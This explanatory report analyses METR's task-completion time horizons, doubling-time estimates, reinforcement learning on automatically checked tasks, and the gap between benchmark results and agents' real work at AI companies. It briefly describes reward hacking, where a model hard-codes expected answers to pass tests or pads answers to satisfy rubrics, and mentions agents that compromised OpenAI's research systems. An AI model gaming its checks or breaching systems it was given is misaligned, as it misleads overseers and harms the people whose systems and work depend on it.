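The hours in a two-hour time horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

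GPT-5's chance of success varies widely among tasks of about the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Every run ended the same way in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning a failed agent is therefore less useful than it sounds. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt after a failure will work only about one time in six.

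The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code might need far less time for the same job. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

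METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, because a program must be able to score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter.

### The record up to May 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the set of 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the old and new estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row shows Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

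| Model | Released | First estimate | Newer estimate | Confidence interval of newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
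| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by more than half even though the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance. The intervals reflect this kind of uncertainty. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing a random selection from its own tasks and attempts and measuring how much the horizon changes.

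The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because nearly all the tasks were within the model's ability. By Cotra's count, only 19 software engineering tasks in the set took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation makes the estimate unstable instead of making scores level off. The upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's horizon to 8 or 20 hours.

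In May 2026 METR added the last model to its old chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend. Later in the year METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based that judgement mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. So for about six months, the case that horizons were still growing depended more on expert opinion than on a measured curve.

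### Doubling times

Estimates of the doubling time differ a great deal depending on the tasks and the starting year:

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Original set | from 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original set | from 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
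| Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting year, which suggests that progress sped up. Time Horizon 1.1 gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and the 2025 paper's seven months is well above that range. Epoch AI's study of acceleration also found that the time horizon grew faster after reasoning models arrived. The estimates that start in 2024 are less reliable because they use fewer models over a shorter period.

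Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Older models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Both figures are valid, since they describe progress on somewhat different sets of tasks.

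A rough check from the table of models gives a similar pace. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which means it doubled every 3.3 months. If we use the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be five months, still faster than the trend in the original paper.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. They also say in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others that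 were more open-ended. The models did worse on the open-ended tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

Growth continued on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Both news articles say it previously doubled every four months, which matches the Time Horizon 1.1 figure since 2023 rather than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

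The two new figures fit the older record reasonably well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about elevenfold from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using the newer estimate for GPT-5. That is a doubling every 3.7 months. At the old pace of a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about 13 hours by September 2026. Starting from GPT-5's first estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.1 months, so the exact pace depends on which set of tasks is used to estimate the starting point.

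The longer tasks address the worst weakness of the old set, which had no tasks above 30 hours to limit the estimates for strong models. But long tasks are also the hardest to time, so the lengths given for very long ones are more likely to be estimated than measured. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the others. Lee calculates that paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

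### Forecasts that fell behind

The post that announced the 2025 paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), forecast that if the trend of the past six years lasted two to four more, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks some time between March 2027 and March 2029. In April 2026 Lee extended a similar pace and expected a 40-hour horizon in 2027. The horizon METR measured reached a working week in November 2026, ahead of both forecasts. METR's forecast was about general-purpose agents, though, and a 50% success rate on software tasks falls some way short of that.

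Ajeya Cotra's forecast is a better test because she gave a date and a range. On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and chose 24 hours as her median, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

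Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. Its estimated time horizon of 12 hours was still below Cotra's forecast range, but ten months remained, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. On 5 March, by which time she worked at METR, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

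By November the horizon had reached about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range, with more than a month left in the year. She had started from the right suspicion but adjusted too little for it, so her January median was clearly too low. Her March revision, which followed a single result with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, may turn out to be too high. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in September becomes roughly 75 by the end of December. But GPT-6 Astra is no longer the strongest model, so 100 hours is still possible.

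### How the choice of curve changes the hours

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its calculation, a mathematical penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry then examined other reasonable choices in the calculation, and most of them also lowered the figures for recent models.

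Opus 4.6 sometimes fails easy tasks. In one test, Barry changed its record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on short tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it extends further towards long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

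Barry also removed the tasks whose solutions are public. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7. A group of five public tasks about AI research accounted for most of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate. He takes the drop as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

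None of these changes rules out rapid growth. Reasonable alternatives generally stay within the published intervals, and cutting a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months by 40% would set it back by less than three months. But these changes are a good reason not to treat a small difference between two leading models as meaningful.

### When three minutes is almost as hard as thirty

METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026. They used data on which models had passed each of the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, using the same family of methods as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

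The curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an agent than one that takes a few minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The new curves also predicted results better than METR's approach on tasks not used in the fitting, by all twelve of the statisticians' measures.

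Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction doesn't explain away the growth since early 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR's calculation, like the ECI's, ignores release dates, so the steady rise isn't an assumption of the method. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled plot almost exactly matched METR's original chart. Even where the chart misstates the minutes, it still seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks.

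The flat stretch is a bigger worry for interpreting future results than past ones. Nobody knew about it until enough models had passed through it, and the statisticians see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should be a straight line for longer tasks. If two-week tasks are hardly more difficult for an agent than three-day ones, a small gain in ability would make the horizon jump. If difficulty instead rises steeply over that range, the horizon would seem to stall while the agents kept improving. The tasks METR added in November lie in this unexplored range, so the relation between their length and difficulty needs the same check before anyone reads much into a sudden change of pace.

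### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, but people vary widely in how long they take on the same task. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. His rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

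*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November, is a fuller reanalysis. It carries the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and includes the attempts in which people failed. METR leaves those attempts out of its averages, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest tend to give up. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

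The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. At the latest pace, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. That difference matters much more to an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a two-day job than to someone asking whether agents have stopped improving.

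Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length could distort the measured pace of growth. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which can't be checked with the available data. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks, true growth would be slower than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release data on who attempted which tasks, which could settle whether stronger engineers got the harder ones.

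### Whether very long tasks are really long

Cotra doubts that hours of human work will remain a good unit once horizons reach several weeks. Two people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But a team would normally split a month of software development into parts, write down how they fit together and work on several at once. She thinks many projects that take months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

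If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of almost any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The measured horizon could then jump from weeks to years with little change in the underlying model. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a project that fifty people could finish in a week would count as a week's work, however many hours they spent on it in total.

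## Why do some abilities advance faster than others?

Agents have advanced quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check, while the top chatbot ratings on Arena have risen slowly. One likely reason is that developers now train their models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can grade the model's work. Programs can grade code much more easily than a letter or a piece of advice.

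### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at programming. One of many thousands of training problems is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number when the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. The problem comes with tests, one of which checks that the function returns 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2.

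The model writes several attempts, say eight, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program then runs every attempt against the tests. Six attempts sort the list and return a single number from the middle. That works for lists of odd length but gives 3 for the list above, so they fail. The other two average the middle pair and pass. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines the reward for this kind of task as 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, so a nearly correct attempt gets 0.

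The last step is to update the model. In a common method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in 2024, the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group average, here 0.25. Passing attempts score 0.75 above the average and failing ones 0.25 below it. The procedure then makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. It doesn't identify which line was wrong, but habits that help to pass tests, such as allowing for lists of even length, appear more often in passing attempts, so training strengthens them over thousands of problems.

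If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. For code, they can produce such problems in bulk, for example by removing a feature from working software that already has tests and asking the model to rebuild it.

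The tests have to be good, though, because a function that just stores the expected answers would also earn a reward of 1. This is called reward hacking, and it makes a model better at passing the tests without making it better at the job.

### What an essay or a piece of advice lacks

The model can still write eight attempts at an essay on the causes of the First World War, but a computer can't run them to find out which are good. People could grade them, but at ten minutes per essay, a million attempts would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. A computer can test a short function in under a second.

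Graders also make mistakes. If each one picks the better of two essays 70% of the time, it takes a majority vote of 15 independent graders to be right 95% of the time. Adding graders doesn't correct a bias they all share. If they all prefer longer essays, the model will learn to write longer ones.

Developers usually avoid the cost with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. It is fast, but it copies the graders' biases, and the model being trained may find poor answers that the reward model overrates. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimised for open-ended writing without an automatic check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

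Another problem with advice is that its results may take years to appear. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice never finds out how staying would have turned out. Newsroom America gives a similar example from research, where it can take a long time to learn whether a new direction was a good choice.

### Longer reasoning, tools and long jobs

Automatic checks are also useful after training. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20% of attempts. If it can try ten times and test each result, its chance of finding a solution is 1 - 0.8^10, or 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are less independent, so the true gain is smaller. Even without a test, a model can choose its most common answer to a mathematics problem, as o1 did on the AIME exam. That method doesn't work for essays, because ten essays will all be different. The model has to judge which is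 best, so more computing power helps only as far as its judgement is sound.

Tools let an agent find and repair its own mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one error ruins the result, it finishes 35% of ten-step jobs. If tests catch 80% of its errors and it repairs 90% of those, its success rate per step rises to 97%, and it finishes 75% of the jobs. A chatbot answering one message usually has no equivalent of a failed test, unless the user points out the mistake.

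Long jobs also magnify small improvements in the model itself:

| Success rate per step | One-step request | 10-step job | 50-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model whose accuracy improves from 95% to 99% gets four more chat requests right out of every hundred, which most users wouldn't notice. The same improvement at each step turns an agent that nearly always fails at 50-step jobs into one that usually succeeds. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can recover from some errors. But agents could pull ahead of chatbots in this way even if training improved every kind of answer equally.

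### What companies choose to train for

AI companies also have good reasons to concentrate on code. Businesses pay for coding agents, and AI companies' own engineers can use them to build the next model. These companies rarely publish how they divide training between subjects, so the evidence that they concentrate on code is indirect.

Progress on WeirdML's programming tasks hasn't sped up, even though a computer can check the results. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training hasn't focused on the test's conditions. If so, automatic checking makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to train models for the conditions being tested.

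Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's released Llama model ranked lower on Arena because it had not been tuned for it. This suggests that conversational performance depends on training priorities too, so some of the slowdown in Arena ratings may reflect what companies have chosen to work on. Companies could choose to put more work into conversation, but Arena gains from tuning may come as much from style as from better answers.

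### Rewards for work without an automatic check

One way to extend reinforcement learning to advice or essays is to split quality into a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats the pass-or-fail check as a special case, a rubric with only one criterion. With k criteria whose weights add up to 1, the reward is

reward = w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wk·ck

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. A language model usually marks the answer. Suppose someone asks whether to lend a brother €10,000. The rubric might give 0.4 for asking whether they can afford to lose the money, 0.3 for suggesting a written agreement and 0.3 for mentioning the effect on the relationship. An answer that does only the first two scores 0.7.

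A bland answer that mentions all three points would earn the full 1.0. A better one might notice that the brother has already failed to repay two loans and advise against a third, but it would earn only 0.4 if it met just the first criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of failure in practice. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly on criteria for whether something is present, such as completeness. A stronger marker didn't solve the problem, because the rubric left out important ways for an answer to be bad.

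Rubrics can still help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes an experiment that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining them worked better than either reward alone. *Aligning Autoresearch* instead tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, which avoids having to list everything that makes writing good.

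### Whether the gains carry over

Developers would not need such methods if training on mathematics and code also made models better at everything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by varying the training prompts and the type of reward separately, since the two normally change together. It measured the gains on both checkable and open-ended tasks.

Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and they were larger when the training prompts were more open-ended. When the reward was an automatic check, these gains levelled off whichever prompts the researchers used. This supports the view that the current emphasis on checkable tasks holds back progress in conversation. It also means that the reward caused the levelling off, since the same kind of model kept improving with a different reward.

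Surprisingly, training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved models' mathematical ability nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. So automatic checking can't be the whole reason mathematical ability has advanced so fast, at least in training runs of this size.

The runs were small, at 20 to 27 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip). The models answered single messages without extended reasoning, and the experiment didn't include agents. A reward model's mistakes may matter much more in a long run, because the model in training has more time to find and exploit them. The experiment is good evidence that carry-over is limited in one direction, but weak evidence about how much occurs in the largest models.

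### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a few tasks that call for judgement about AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's own use, and METR's staff scored the designs.

News reports differ on the result. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports more mildly that none was good enough for METR to use, though a flawed design could still be a useful starting point. Both articles draw on MIT Technology Review's coverage, so they aren't independent sources.

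Both articles quote the same ratings from METR, which put Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and performance a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These ratings are safer to rely on than either article's paraphrase, although neither article defines the bar or gives the number of designs. If staff used none of the designs, a rating just above the bar presumably didn't mean that a design was ready to use.

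In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, though neither article gives the margin. The test was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings, which METR (2026) had used in September as one of five tasks for evaluating Opus 5.5. If people supplied the ratings, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with them, which could be because it reasons badly or because it weighs the arguments differently from the raters.

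Faisal concludes that AI is improving "far slower" at work that is hard to verify, but the results he describes show only that models are worse at such work. Going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year could be rapid progress. Verbal ratings have no fixed distance between them, so nobody can compare that change with a tenfold rise in the time horizon.

In METR's earlier tests in June, Claude Mythos 5 did very well on hard software tasks but showed poor judgement on a more open-ended research task. METR found that it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. An agent that chooses a poor measure of success could spend a week improving a number that doesn't matter while passing every automatic check. When METR evaluated Mythos 5.2, it still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

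### Whether the gap is one of measurement

A rival explanation is that judgement is improving just as fast, but nobody can measure it well. The AI newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Progress is therefore easiest to see on the same tasks that suit reinforcement learning. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports.

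Mistakes by judges can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a new chatbot gives the better answer 80% of the time, but judges recognise the better answer only 60% of the time. It would then win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56% of the votes. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 42 points, instead of the 241 it would have if judges always recognised the better answer. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports growing evidence that apparent plateaus on benchmarks can come from judges' errors or the limits of a measurement.

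But voters' errors would make progress appear to slow down only if voters got worse at telling answers apart as the answers improved, because a constant error rate would shrink every year's gain in the same way. This is plausible, since a wrong date is easier to notice than a subtle flaw in otherwise expert advice, but it needs separate evidence.

The results of the training experiments are harder to explain as a measurement problem. *Where and What to Reward?* used the same judges for models trained with different rewards, and the results held when the researchers changed the judges. If training made no difference to open-ended work, these models should have scored about the same. But as the rubric experiment showed, a model trained to score well with a reward model may also score well with a judge that has similar preferences, without giving better answers. The true gap between the two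 kinds of training could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

Training probably explains part of the gap between agents and chatbots, and the way errors add up over long jobs explains another part. Most of the uncertainty about the size of the gap comes from measurement. Having the same experts grade a mix of answers from old and new models, without knowing which is which, would show whether the models' judgement is improving. Repeating the test every year would give some idea of the pace. Even then, the experts would have to be able to recognise an answer better than their own.

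## Do gains on tests carry over into real work?

METR's judgement tasks are still tests designed in advance. AI companies can also examine the ordinary jobs their own employees give to agents, and OpenAI began publishing figures on this in 2026. Agents fail at these jobs far more often than you would expect from METR's time horizons. Their success rates have risen fast, though, so the dispute is mostly about how large the gap between tests and real work is and whether it is widening.

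### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares agents' work in March and October. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

A logistic curve like METR's turns such success rates into approximate time horizons. The last two rows below are based on the assumption that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

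| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

October's 50% horizon is almost the same as the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first estimated for GPT-5. By this rough comparison, agents did about as well at OpenAI's real work in October 2026 as GPT-5 had done on METR's tests fourteen months earlier.

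The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

Nobody timed people on these tasks. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that the company grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether each had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two editions' figures can't be combined into one series. If the November figures also leave out uncertain outcomes, and these make up a fifth of all tasks, the true success rate in the shorter band could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

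In September OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On October's curve, an agent working alone has only a 17% chance of completing a task of 24 working hours. Both can be true because human direction helps a great deal. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

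### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

METR can give an old model and a new one the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose different tasks every month. The company cautioned that the researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

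The choice matters because success varies widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Suppose every task delegated in March had involved writing that kind of code, and by October 39% involved monitoring instead, with the rest unchanged. The overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved.

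There is some reason to worry that a change in the mix of tasks explains the rise, since OpenAI reported a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs between January and August. But the use of agents for research code, the largest category in January, also grew, and only an enormous shift in the mix would produce the whole rise.

People may also be handing over harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that, among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the share who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Even among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, researchers who trust agents more may delegate vaguer jobs with more ways to go wrong. That would hold the success rate down while the agents improved.

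So the trend could be too steep or too shallow. OpenAI could find out by giving October's agents a sample of requests from March, along with the code as it stood then.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam used these data in November 2026 to criticize forecasts built on METR's chart. He compared horizons at 80% success because an agent that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it. For OpenAI, he found that the horizon estimated from tests was 33 times the horizon inside the company. For Google, the factor was 41, based on figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

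Naam also puts the test-based horizon of the most capable models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Division gives the internal horizons themselves, and multiplying those by 33 and 41 gives the estimates for matching models:

| Horizon at 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On real work inside the company | 12 min | 9 min |
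| Test-based estimate for a matching model | 6.6 h | 6.2 h |
| Test-based estimate for the most capable models | 26.7 h | 26.7 h |

The numbers hold up fairly well. The 12-minute figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's two published success rates. The 6.6-hour figure is close to what METR's results imply. METR found that models such as GPT-6 Astra have a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. If their curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, their 80% horizon is about 7 hours.

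The factors of 133 and 177 are less useful because they compare agents at OpenAI and Google with the strongest models anywhere, so they reflect differences between companies as well as the gap between tests and real work. A factor of 33 is already very large, equal to five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

### Objections to the comparison

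Critics have objected to Naam that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable method work. METR's task designers try to avoid impossible tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible at every length, an agent could never succeed at more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. Counting only the possible tasks would raise October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. That would cut the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold, so impossible tasks could explain an important part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

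Another objection is that Naam estimated the models' time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because he didn't have METR measurements for all of them. But about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the scores would have to be about 25 points too high to produce a 33-fold gap by error alone. That is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap is also large using METR's direct measurement of 40 hours at 50% success, which is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data.

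Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. That wouldn't affect the factors of 33 and 41, which compare models with themselves, but it might mean that OpenAI and Google are a poor guide to what the best agents can do. Anthropic has published a different measure, which The Rundown AI reports as Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

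Outsiders can't settle the matter from the one independent review either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible. The missing evidence also limits his argument, since some of the forecasters he criticises now rely on that assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues cited it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) when they moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. Short horizons at OpenAI count against such a forecast, but they don't refute an estimate of progress at Anthropic.

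A difference in whose time is measured may explain more of the gap than any of these objections. METR's chart measures tasks by how long they take a capable engineer who is new to the code. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites a small test in which METR tried models on issues from its own codebase. METR's engineers fixed those issues 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times METR normally uses. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would take, a task that counts as one hour at OpenAI might count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's chart. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

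Witkin uses the result to argue that METR overstates what agents can do. His criticism is fair from an employer's perspective, because the alternative to an agent is usually someone who knows the code. But the result also means that Naam may be comparing hours worked by people who know the code with hours worked by people who don't. Unfamiliar code and impossible tasks could together explain most of the gap, even if agents are no worse at real work than at tests of the same difficulty.

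### Whether the gap is growing

A short horizon today doesn't show how fast the horizon has been growing, if at all. If work inside companies always ran a year and a half behind the tests, forecasts based on METR's chart would only need a later date. If the gap keeps growing, they also overstate the pace. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

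The published success rates rule out a plateau over these months unless the change in tasks explains nearly all of the improvement. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). The length of task they could finish at that level of success therefore more than doubled in seven months, whichever curve is fitted to the data.

Naam is probably right that the gap between tests and real work has widened at an 80% success rate, but it has widened much less at 50%. Going by the fitted curves, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. METR's pace would have given 3.8-fold growth over the same period.

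Even this difference is uncertain, because it depends on October's curve being shallower than March's, and each month's slope is estimated from only two rounded percentages. If the slope had been 0.81 in both months, as for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the horizons would have grown 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold, about as fast as on the tests or faster. Naam's own comparison of growth covers only four months. Midway through, on 20 July, OpenAI imposed strict new controls on its research systems after agents had compromised them, and those controls may have made some jobs harder for agents to finish.

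If October's curve really is shallower, impossible or badly described tasks are a likely cause. Better models would still fail these tasks, just as an excellent employee can't complete a form when half the information is missing. Those failures would hold the 80% horizon down while the 50% horizon rose.

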